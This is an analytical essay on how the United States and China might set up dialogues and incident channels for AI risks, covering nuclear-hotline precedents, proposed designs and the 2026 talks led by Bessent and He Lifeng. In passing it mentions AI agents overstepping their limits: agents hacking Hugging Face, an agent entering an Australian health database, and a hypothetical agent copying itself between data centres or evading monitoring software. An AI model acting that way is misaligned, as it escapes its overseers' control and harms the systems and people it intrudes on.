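Trump and Xi's understanding of November 2026, as Bessent described it, is broader because it covers major military operations in general. It may also be weaker, since a human can be "involved" in an operation without controlling it. Two leaders can agree on such wording in any setting. The case for military talks is strongest when the two sides have to decide whether the wording applies to warning data, or what counts as a major operation, because those decisions require people who know how the systems work.

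### Cyber warnings through a nuclear channel

Governments have used an existing arms control channel for a new technology before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow connected by a dedicated link. The centres sent notifications about missile launches and treaty inspections, in agreed formats and at any hour. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin authorised using the same link for urgent messages about cyber incidents. They also agreed to create a direct line between senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin, and to have their computer emergency teams exchange technical information.

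The centres already had staff and translators, so nobody had to build a new office or find out whom to call. Both governments were also used to treating the centres' messages as official and factual.

The best-known use of the link for a cyber matter was on 31 October 2016, when the Obama administration warned Russia about interference in the American presidential election. The White House confirmed this the following month and said it had seen no increase in malicious activity against the voting process on election day. Russia may not have planned such an attack, so this doesn't show that the warning worked. The warning also came after Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails and others had published them. It concerned deliberate interference, whereas for AI the link would be useful mainly for reporting accidents that neither government wants.

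The episode shows that the link could deliver a message between governments that were accusing each other of serious wrongdoing, but it gives much less evidence about whether the staff could handle a technical emergency. An officer who receives notice of a missile test knows what to do with it, but a notice that an AI agent is copying itself between data centres would, within minutes, have to reach someone who understands it.

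Karson and Koh, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggest copying the staffing of the American centre, where a State Department official is the director and a senior military officer is the deputy. An AI version could keep a diplomat in charge and take its deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main contact with frontier AI developers.

However, the claim that notification systems already exist is much weaker for the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, because the old systems connect Washington with Moscow. When Karson and Koh wrote, before the two countries agreed on a channel for AI alerts, Washington and Beijing had only a leaders' hotline, a defence telephone link and ad hoc contacts. A call on the defence link takes 48 hours' notice to arrange, which is too slow for a fast-moving AI incident. Karson and Koh would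 place an AI channel in civilian agencies, partly because political disputes have disrupted military contacts before.

### China's choice of coordinator

China's foreign ministry connects AI and arms control through one official, Sun Xiaobo, who heads its arms control department and is also its coordinator for AI affairs. Karson and Koh note that he co-chaired China's dialogue on AI with the United Kingdom.

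A foreign government that sets up a civilian AI dialogue with China may therefore find itself talking to an arms control diplomat. This could help, because he can connect a discussion of model testing with one about weapons without waiting for another department. It could also encourage China to treat civilian AI as a matter for bargaining between rivals. One appointment is weak evidence for either effect, since a foreign ministry has to assign a new subject to some department.

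Putting AI into arms control and military talks doesn't solve the problem of expertise. Karson and Koh think China's foreign ministry would need help from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. They even consider making that agency the lead host for an incident channel.

### Rand's objection

Lindsay Rand, a nuclear policy researcher at Stanford, watched delegates call almost unanimously for more discussion of AI at a July 2024 meeting in Geneva to prepare for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference. This surprised her because they agreed on little else. A month later, she warned in a commentary, *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (Rand, 2024), that adding AI to nuclear talks could damage nuclear diplomacy and do little for AI.

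Rand's main concern is issue linkage. Russia had repeatedly refused to negotiate on arms control with the United States because of the war in Ukraine, saying that it could not separate matters that affect strategic stability. She expects the same to happen to AI. A state might refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command unless its rivals first reduced the missiles that threaten its ability to retaliate. It would have some reason to, because a country that fears losing its weapons in a first strike wants to decide quickly, and AI could help it do that. But its rivals probably wouldn't give up the missiles. The dispute about missiles would then block progress on AI, and the disagreement over AI would add to the existing disputes.

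Rand also thinks that diplomats tend to discuss AI too vaguely. If they call it a revolution in warfare without saying which uses they mean, they may add to the fear that drives an arms race. Governments that want to lead in AI may also suspect that a broad discussion is meant to restrict their industries. She would start with narrow technical topics, such as using AI to analyse satellite images when verifying a treaty, and how to handle disputes over the results. She would leave AI in nuclear command until later, because it is more contentious and harder to define.

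The third problem is that nuclear diplomats don't need to know anything about AI to do their jobs, and some of their meetings exclude outside experts who understand it. Rand wants policymakers to learn the basics of AI first, and technical specialists to take part alongside strategists.

Her alternative is a dedicated group, modelled on the expert group on autonomous weapons. It would work on specific uses of AI, developing shared terms and ways to test what systems can do. It would report its findings to the wider nuclear forums, including the meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises. Governments could also use the findings to reduce risks on their own, without waiting for an agreement.

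The delegates in Geneva hoped instead that AI would revive stalled talks, because states that disagree on other issues still share an interest in avoiding an accident. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which came three months after Rand's article, gives this some support. China was generally reluctant to discuss its nuclear forces with the United States, yet it agreed on a point about nuclear command, the topic Rand wanted to postpone. But the two leaders agreed this bilaterally, with no broader nuclear negotiation to delay it, so the case doesn't refute her warning about multilateral forums. There is also little sign that it led to other nuclear agreements. When the review conference met in 2026, it deadlocked over Iran despite the interest in AI.

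Rand's model has had mixed results since she recommended it. In 2024 she noted that the autonomous weapons group had failed to agree on definitions. Two years later the group agreed on a characterisation, but after it reported back, the review conference weakened the mandate under the same consensus rule as before. A separate group can give diplomats better material, but the governments that receive its report can still link it to other disputes.

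A group on nuclear command would be harder to run than one on autonomous weapons, because governments would have to discuss warning and communication systems that they keep secret from each other. Satellite images are an easier place to start, because experts could test software on commercial pictures of places everyone already knows about and compare how often it mistakes an ordinary lorry for a missile launcher.

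## The case for a separate dialogue on civilian AI

Companies build the most capable AI systems for ordinary customers. They decide how to test a model, who gets access to it, and whether to publish it for anyone to copy. Supporters of a separate dialogue want governments to discuss these decisions, instead of dealing with the consequences one at a time in talks about cyberattacks or weapons.

Supporters of a separate dialogue point out that a single model can create several kinds of risk. Suppose a company finds in testing that its new model can break into networks, explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen and evade the software that monitors it. Cyber diplomats could take up the first finding and biological weapons specialists the second, but it isn't obvious who would take up the third. All three findings come from the same tests, and the company would consider them together when deciding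 whether to release the model.

The last argument, made by Karson and Koh, is that the existing lines of communication between Washington and Beijing are too slow, too easily disrupted by political disputes, and short of expertise and agreed procedures. The two governments don't even have shared definitions, because AI emergencies are so new.

A small survey gives the case partial support. For *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six people from unofficial dialogues and AI safety, to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The four topics rated highest overall were AI's contribution to chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk. The first three are mostly about what a civilian model lets people do. However,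 the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks, nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software. The survey is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, found through personal contacts and referrals, but the former officials were more pessimistic than the other respondents.

### A channel for urgent incidents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published two designs in 2026. In the first, which they describe as provisional, Karson and Koh propose a channel between the United States and China only, because those countries lead in frontier AI and two parties need less coordination than many. It would carry technical facts about incidents, and officials would also use it between incidents so that they knew how it worked in an emergency. Both governments would formally recognise the channel and house it in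 civilian agencies. It would be voluntary, with no enforceable commitments, and the two governments could add subjects or countries later.

These features make the channel easy to accept but also easy to ignore. A government embarrassed by a failure at one of its companies could keep quiet about it without breaking any promise.

Karson and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is tampered with or misused, and so endangers life or property. The danger must also require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less accurate.

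This is a high bar. It is debatable whether the agents that hacked Hugging Face endangered life or property on that scale, and the agent that entered the Australian health database probably didn't. Karson and Koh give the theft of a model by criminals as an example, but the danger might appear only months later, when someone uses the stolen copy.

Other experts suggest different thresholds for using an incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, but it could also produce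 so many calls that officials stop treating them as urgent.

Karson and Koh propose three tiers of use, drawing on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, describes information sharing as a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event, and incident response is a separate activity. Smaller intrusions could presumably go into the continuous exchange. Karson and Koh prefer "notification" to "reporting" because "reporting" sounds like a regulatory duty.

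The governments would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI governance in general, and they would handle clearly hostile acts by a state elsewhere. But in the first hours of an incident, officials may not know whether a state is behind it. They could still report what an AI agent is doing to a network without saying who sent it, although a government that suspects the other side will probably be careful about what it reveals.

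The State Department would lead for the United States, and its new Bureau of Emerging Threats will probably deal with models that have advanced cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would support it, using its agreements with major developers to evaluate models before release. China's foreign ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which also has access to senior leaders. The Cyberspace Administration is both a Party organ and a state body, and Karson and Koh think it should take part as a state body.

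The choice of Chinese agency also affects the subject of the talks. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, agrees that the Cyberspace Administration is the best counterpart on mandatory testing. For a broad conversation about AI policy, he would choose the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI policy across the government. If Bessent leads for the United States, his most logical counterpart is He Lifeng, the Politburo member in charge of economic relations with Washington.

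The proposed hosts may also lack the capacity they need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists about ten American agencies that could contribute, and concludes that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or diplomacy with China on AI risks. China has a similar problem. In both countries, the people who know most about testing often lack authority, and those with authority can't evaluate the most advanced models. A separate dialogue would at least give each government a reason to decide who is in charge.

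A government can also use a channel to share only what it knows. Triolo thinks both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Karson and Koh accept that these reporting systems are underdeveloped but would not wait for them, because setting up the channel will take time too. Their argument seems reasonable for visible incidents, such as a power cut, but is less convincing for failures that only the company has noticed.

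China might also demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to see roughly the same danger, since neither would then want to hold up a channel it needs. They see some signs of this. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber capabilities, seems to have changed the Trump administration's approach to frontier AI. China's 2025 emergency response plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. These examples suggest that both governments worry about AI, but they don't show that either would give up a bargaining advantage to discuss it.

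### A standing dialogue with several groups

The institute's second design followed in September 2026, as officials from the two countries prepared to meet. Karson Elmgren, who wrote the first with Clarissa Koh, now worked with Sarah Godek. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a permanent body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents;
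- routinely sharing information on risks, incidents and domestic governance;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

The two governments would appoint representatives to lead a coordinating group, which would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity representatives and people from industry. The two sides would introduce this structure in phases. Godek and Elmgren adapt it from the long-running US-China talks on military safety at sea. They conclude from earlier dialogues that rivals keep meeting when the schedule is regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit.

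In the new dialogue, the cybersecurity representatives would come from both the military and the civilian side, while existing defence channels would deal with military AI in the physical world. The dividing line is therefore closer to digital versus physical than to civilian versus military. For example, the armed forces would use their own channels to discuss an autonomous naval drone hitting a Chinese ship, but the new dialogue could take up a military AI agent breaking into a Chinese network.

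This has a practical advantage, because a victim may not be able to tell an intrusion by a military agent from one by a company's agent. But it also brings military officials into a dialogue that the first design would have left to civilian agencies, partly to protect it from political disputes.

The other important addition is a review after an incident. Governments could use it to explain an accident and agree on how to prevent another, which they can't do with a brief warning. Yet it's hard to review a failure for long without asking who was responsible, and Karson and Koh had deliberately left out attribution. A company may also not want a rival state's officials to learn exactly how its model failed.

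### Why 2026 might differ from 2024

The United States and China tried a separate dialogue once before, in Geneva in May 2024. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026), who studies AI diplomacy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. Singer concludes that the meeting made no meaningful progress. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by contrast, credits the talks with the statement on human control of nuclear weapons later that year.

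Singer argued in May 2026 that conditions had improved because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. His example is Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled Anthropic's. This shows that Chinese researchers can now take part in a technical conversation, but not whom Beijing would send. In September, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University observed in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that China had not publicly set out an agenda or specific aims, which left the Americans to shape much of the discussion.

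Singer would start with how to test models for extreme risks. Officials could compare ways of organising "red teams", groups that try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. He thinks they should not reveal specialised knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data. He also rejects any "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

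It may be difficult to keep chips out of a civilian AI dialogue. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls them the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. Kimmel argues that governments already discuss export controls in economic channels and should leave them there. Chinese officials would then have another place to raise the subject, but they could still raise it in the AI talks too.

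In a 2025 study, Siddiqui, McGlynn, Ding and colleagues compared more than 40 American and Chinese official and company documents on AI governance in their original languages. They found areas of strong and moderate overlap in how the two countries perceive risks and approach governance. But the two countries can use similar words with different aims. Kimmel notes that when Xi calls for "secure and controllable" AI, he may mean protecting China's own technology from foreign threats as well as protecting users. This is a good reason to begin with definitions, as Godek and Elmgren propose.

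### Chinese arguments for a limited agenda

Several Chinese scholars also want a limited agenda, though their reasons differ from the American ones. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University, accepts talks on cyberattacks, AI-enabled fraud, loss of control, critical infrastructure and crisis communication. But she warns that AI security "should not become an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as security matters. She argues that this would leave governments less room to cooperate.

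In *Shared safety responsibility*, an article for China Daily, Cai sets out three principles: a limited agenda, reciprocity and openness to other countries. Reciprocity would mean that both sides exchange testing methods and incident reports. She says China could support shared terms and compatible formats for evaluations, but could not accept one country's test results as an international standard. She also rules out using safety evaluations as a pretext for intrusive audits of trained models or their data.

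Her warning conflicts with the first American priority, which is to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anyone, including criminals, can download an open model, and Chinese companies are among the leading publishers of them. Any serious discussion of the American priority would therefore soon turn to open models, which Cai wants to protect. But she objects to blanket restrictions, not to discussing open models, so the two positions aren't completely incompatible. The talks could consider which capabilities make a model too dangerous to publish.

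Xiao reports that the response to the Hugging Face attack relied partly on an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and she presents this as a sign of the importance of international cooperation. But the defenders needed only a published model, not an agreement between governments, so the example supports Cai's concern about open models better than it supports a new dialogue.

In May, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and urged both governments to choose narrow topics. Her September agenda was still fairly wide, covering misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and effects on society, such as harm to children and changes in employment. She expected misuse to offer the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, perhaps including voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. Effects on society might be the least politically sensitive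 topic.

Discussing children's safety could help officials get used to working together, but it would take time they need for incidents. Xiao's most practical suggestion is to begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and build from there. Her views and Cai's are not official policy, so they are better evidence of what Chinese experts consider acceptable than of what Beijing will agree to.

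### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN already has a multilateral dialogue that leaves out military uses, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established it through resolution 79/325, following a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, according to the United Nations. Accredited companies, researchers and civil society groups can attend, but individuals can't attend in a purely personal capacity, as eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains. In Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*, UN technology envoy Amandeep Gill describes it as a "dialogue of dialogues", meant to connect existing initiatives rather than replace them.

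The first meeting, on 6 and 7 July 2026, had safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of its four themes. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries, though a speaker at the meeting put the number of countries at 170.

In the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, a machine transcript of the session on that theme, Costa Rica, which co-chaired the session, proposed work for governments to do before the next meeting. They would work on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reporting and tests in many languages, but would not need identical laws.

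A speaker from the technology company Infosys explained why even the first step is difficult. His company had tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rulebooks. "Transparency" in an international standard meant that a company must be able to explain its model, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. The aims were similar, but a company that met one requirement might not meet the other. American and Chinese officials could have the same problem with the word "incident".

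The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary of the discussions and some areas of emerging agreement. According to CADE, recurring themes included unequal access to AI, capacity-building, human rights and the protection of children. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027. An annual meeting of this size could help governments agree on vocabulary, and Costa Rica's plan overlaps with the first function in Godek and Elmgren's design. But an annual meeting can't replace a channel for warnings that may have to arrive within minutes.

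### Objections to a separate dialogue

Governments already have hotlines and cyber contacts, so critics can reasonably ask why they need another channel. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, was open to using the existing hotlines if the two countries explicitly agreed to discuss AI incidents on them. His model was a 1971 agreement under which Washington and Moscow used their hotline to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Governments could therefore agree on what to report, and train people to understand the reports, without installing a new telephone line, which answers much of the concern about duplication. They would still have to decide in advance whether officials should call the cyber contacts or the AI contacts when an AI agent attacks a hospital, because choosing during the attack may lose time.

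Another objection is forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body is most likely to favour it. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a Chinese ambition to build alternative institutions for AI governance. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, see China's diplomacy at the UN as a threat to American interests. The United States has similar ambitions. Bessent has spoken of putting American values into AI practices and spreading them worldwide. If a channel only carries warnings, neither side has much to gain from forum shopping. The objection applies more to talks on definitions and testing, because a government could present a bilateral text in other forums as the basis for a global standard.

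Some will also object that the agenda would be civilian in name only. Cai's list includes limits on AI in nuclear command, and Godek and Elmgren's subgroups include military cyber specialists. American contributors might include the National Security Agency and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons. Supporters can reply that "civilian" describes where the technology comes from, not everything it can do. That is a fair reply when the subject is a company's runaway agent or a criminal's misuse of its model. But once officials discuss how their own armed forces use the same model, they are holding military talks, whatever the dialogue is called.

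A channel between two countries leaves out everyone else. Costa Rica, citing a preliminary scientific assessment, told the Geneva meeting that 118 countries have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. Cai also warns against a closed club of technological powers. Speakers whose remarks are summarised in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* called for a larger role for middle powers and an international centre to respond to incidents.

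Supporters answer that the United States and China control most of the relevant technology. By Costa Rica's figures, they hold roughly 75% and 15% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Singer sees their talks as a foundation for wider ones, since measures such as better security at biological laboratories have to be global. This is a good argument for the two countries starting alone, but their talks wouldn't help a third country already under attack. If an American company's AI agent entered an Australian database, Australia would get no warning through a US-China channel. It would have to rely on the company, its own contacts in Washington or the UN's cyber directory.

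## The course the United States and China took: AI beside the economic talks

The United States and China now have a dialogue on AI and have agreed to set up a channel for warnings. The US Treasury Secretary and the Chinese vice premier responsible for trade with America lead the dialogue, and their teams prepare it alongside talks on tariffs and rare earths. The two governments did not assign it to cyber diplomats, arms control officials or a new body for AI.

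### From Geneva to New York

Different officials ran the first talks on AI between the two governments, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led for China, supported by the science ministry and several regulators. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that other Chinese agencies usually handle technical negotiations on AI. China seems to have treated the meeting mainly as a way to stabilize its overall relationship with the United States, much as it had used climate talks, while the Americans wanted to discuss safety and misuse.

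The Geneva talks produced no joint statement, project or rules. Publicly, the Americans called the discussions "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". But the Americans had also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions on AI chips. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons six months later, but after Trump returned to office, his administration showed little interest in resuming the dialogue. According to Geopolitechs, negotiations over AI were then mostly about chips and computing power.

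AI came up again at the Beijing summit in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House had made no formal announcement by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them with a competitor. Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, so the Treasury was already speaking for the American side four months before the first meeting.

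By early September, officials were preparing the first talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026). Chen's sources said the Americans wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested that both governments ask their AI companies to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. The Americans were also concerned about distillation, the training of a smaller model on a larger one's output. The White House had accused a Chinese company of copying an American model this way. That complaint, at least, suited the forum, because trade negotiators are used to dealing with intellectual property.

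China had not yet chosen a leader for its delegation. The obvious choice was He Lifeng, Bessent's usual counterpart, but Chen's sources also mentioned Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors. China chose He. The United States also chose an official who manages relations with the other country rather than one who manages AI. A senior US official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were mainly responsible for China, according to an Axios report that the Chinese news site Guancha summarised.

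Bessent, Greer and He met in New York on 20 September. The plan was to discuss AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues over several hours, with a flexible agenda, so AI was now one item among several rather than the subject of separate talks. The Xinhua report published by China Daily covers AI in one sentence at the end, but it has hardly more detail on trade, so this doesn't prove that AI got little time.

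On 21 September, Bessent said the two sides had agreed at the meeting on a hotline for AI security incidents and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months, according to *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television (凤凰卫视). The economic officials had therefore agreed on the hotline before Trump and Xi met that week.

### Two accounts of one agreement

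The two leaders confirmed the arrangement in Washington. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September (26 September in Beijing). The Chinese foreign ministry described the outcome in similar terms, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two countries would establish a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November.

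But the ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Asked about this on 26 September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, without adopting it. Trump had suggested the new term at the UN on 22 September because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound unreal, according to Infostart's *Mesterséges intelligencia* (2026). Since he uses the term for AI in general, the two names probably refer to the same thing.

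A difference over the agenda could matter more. In his November speech, Bessent put testing practices and ways of keeping humans in command on the agenda, but EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary listed neither. China may well be willing to discuss both, and some Chinese scholars have recommended exchanging test methods. Still, American officials could arrive expecting a technical discussion that the Chinese have not prepared for.

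It is hard to tell how much the change of leadership altered the content. In 2024, security officials and diplomats discussed risk and global governance in general terms. In 2026, Bessent wanted to talk about models as products: how companies test them, who can obtain them, and what happens when one fails. Before the New York meeting, he said he expected to cover both open and closed models. A finance minister might naturally take this approach, but the technology had also changed. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos, so security officials would probably have chosen a more practical agenda too.

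Nor did economic leadership keep military questions out, since Bessent also announced the November understanding on human involvement in military operations.

### Shenzhen and the round due in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Xinhua account in *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

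Trump had been just as vague in an NBC interview on the day of the meeting. He said both leaders favoured at least minimal limits, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The same day, he told the Asia-Pacific summit that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything that would restrain AI, Interfax-Ukraine reported. A voluntary arrangement between the two countries might fit both statements, but a binding one would be hard to reconcile with the second.

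The September agreement had promised a round of talks between officials, separate from the leaders' meeting. As of 21 November, that round had not taken place. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave 27 November as the date and said the two sides were preparing the round within their economic and trade consultations. The date comes from this report alone, which says both governments had confirmed it but quotes neither of them on it and names no source.

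### What the economic channel offers

The main advantage of the economic channel is that its members already meet regularly. During 2025, Bessent held talks with Chinese officials, often including He Lifeng, in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur (Gandhi, 2025, *Trump may visit China in November 2026 to attend Apec Summit*). Organizers of a new AI dialogue would normally have to find participants and persuade both governments to reserve dates, but this one could use an existing working relationship.

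The two countries had also been through a serious dispute in October 2025, when China announced tighter export controls on rare earths and the United States threatened an additional 100% tariff. He, Bessent and Greer held a video call soon afterwards and agreed to arrange another round of talks as soon as possible, according to KBS World's *Top Economic Policymakers from US, China Hold Talks ahead of Leaders' Summit*. They spoke again in December and promised to make full use of their consultations, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

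This is good evidence that the channel can handle a trade war, but weaker evidence that it can handle a dispute about AI. Trade officials have a reason to meet when trade relations get worse, because settling trade disputes is their job. A dispute about AI might not give them the same reason. If one government believed that the other had used an AI agent to attack its power grid, it might not consider a trade meeting the right place to discuss the attack.

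The leaders' attention is another advantage. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December, and each summit gave their officials a deadline. Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major result to present at the September summit, according to Chen's sources. An expert group that meets once a year rarely gets that much interest from a head of state.

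However, a summit deadline gives officials more reason to announce something than to finish a procedure. Trump and Xi could announce an incident channel in September without defining an incident, and "joint guardrails" in November without specifying which risks they cover. The attention may also depend on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", and Trump has only about two years left in office.

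There is also a case for Bessent himself, who might be able to persuade companies to cooperate with any agreement he reached with He. According to the Axios report that Guancha summarised, Bessent joined Trump at a June meeting with the heads of leading AI companies and helped calm a dispute between Anthropic and the White House. People in the industry regarded him as fairly pragmatic, and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. His successor, however, may not have the same contacts.

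### Expertise and competition for time

Finance ministries do not normally test AI models, so if Bessent and He compare testing practices, they will need specialists to explain what a test measures and might miss. Before the September talks, one of Chen's sources said that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and China's science minister, Yin Hejun, could take part, but the Xinhua report of the meeting names only He, Bessent and Greer.

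The delegations in Shenzhen were much the same. 聯合新聞網 lists the US secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury along with the trade representative. The Chinese side included the foreign and finance ministers and the head of the National Development and Reform Commission, which coordinates AI policy. Neither list includes a science minister or anyone from an agency that tests models. But leaders rarely bring testing specialists to a summit, so we can infer little from these lists about who attends the working meetings. Ministers who aren't experts can also lead talks well if they have experts close by and consult them.

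A harder problem to fix is that AI has to compete for time with subjects on which progress is easier. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, said that agricultural trade was relatively simple to advance compared with AI and chip controls, and that both sides might want to start with something easy, which he thought could build trust. It could also lead officials to finish an agreement on farm goods while repeatedly postponing work on defining an AI incident.

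### Whether AI safety could become a bargaining chip

Critics also worry that one side will trade AI safety for something else. For example, a US president who wanted larger soybean purchases could drop a complaint about Chinese models that help criminals. Nothing public shows that either government has made such a bargain, but when the same officials handle all these subjects, they can make one without consulting another ministry.

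The worry became more concrete on 16 November, three days before the summit, when the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was therefore asking China to cooperate on AI safety just after helping to make AI chips harder for it to obtain.

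China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China had some available because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month, and the wider trade truce would end on 10 January 2027. The next round of AI talks would take place while He and Bessent were also dealing with these trade issues.

The two governments have tried to keep the subjects apart, mostly by saying that they are separate. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement on human involvement in military decisions. Xi said that the two countries should manage disagreements they could not resolve at once, to keep conflicts from escalating. Neither side has a way to hold the other to these promises. But the New York agenda put AI and rare earths in the same meeting.

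*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, in The Straits Times, reports that China's readout of the Shenzhen summit promised more cooperation on AI, despite the chip restrictions. This is encouraging, but China may have had another motive. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the newspaper that China urgently needed to stop further export controls and that Trump was Xi's best option for doing so. If she is right, China may have offered to cooperate on AI as part of an effort to keep Trump friendly. That would be a form of issue linkage, as refusing to talk would be, and China might lose interest in the AI dialogue if the talks stopped helping it with chips.

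For the moment, an open exchange of chips for safety seems unlikely. KJZZ reported that Bessent was more hawkish towards China than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had favoured selling it American chips. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips", and would accept selling it none. But this protection against such an exchange depends on the views of particular people, and Trump has listened to both sides. A written rule that officials must answer an incident alert whatever the state of the trade talks would be more reliable.

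### What the incident channel leaves open

Bessent said each government would use the channel to report serious incidents involving its models, but the public statements before the Shenzhen summit did not define "serious". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder, asked in The Straits Times' preview of the talks whether the term covered a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. A market crash would suit a channel run by finance ministries, which already have to respond quickly when markets fail, but the other two incidents would need different people.

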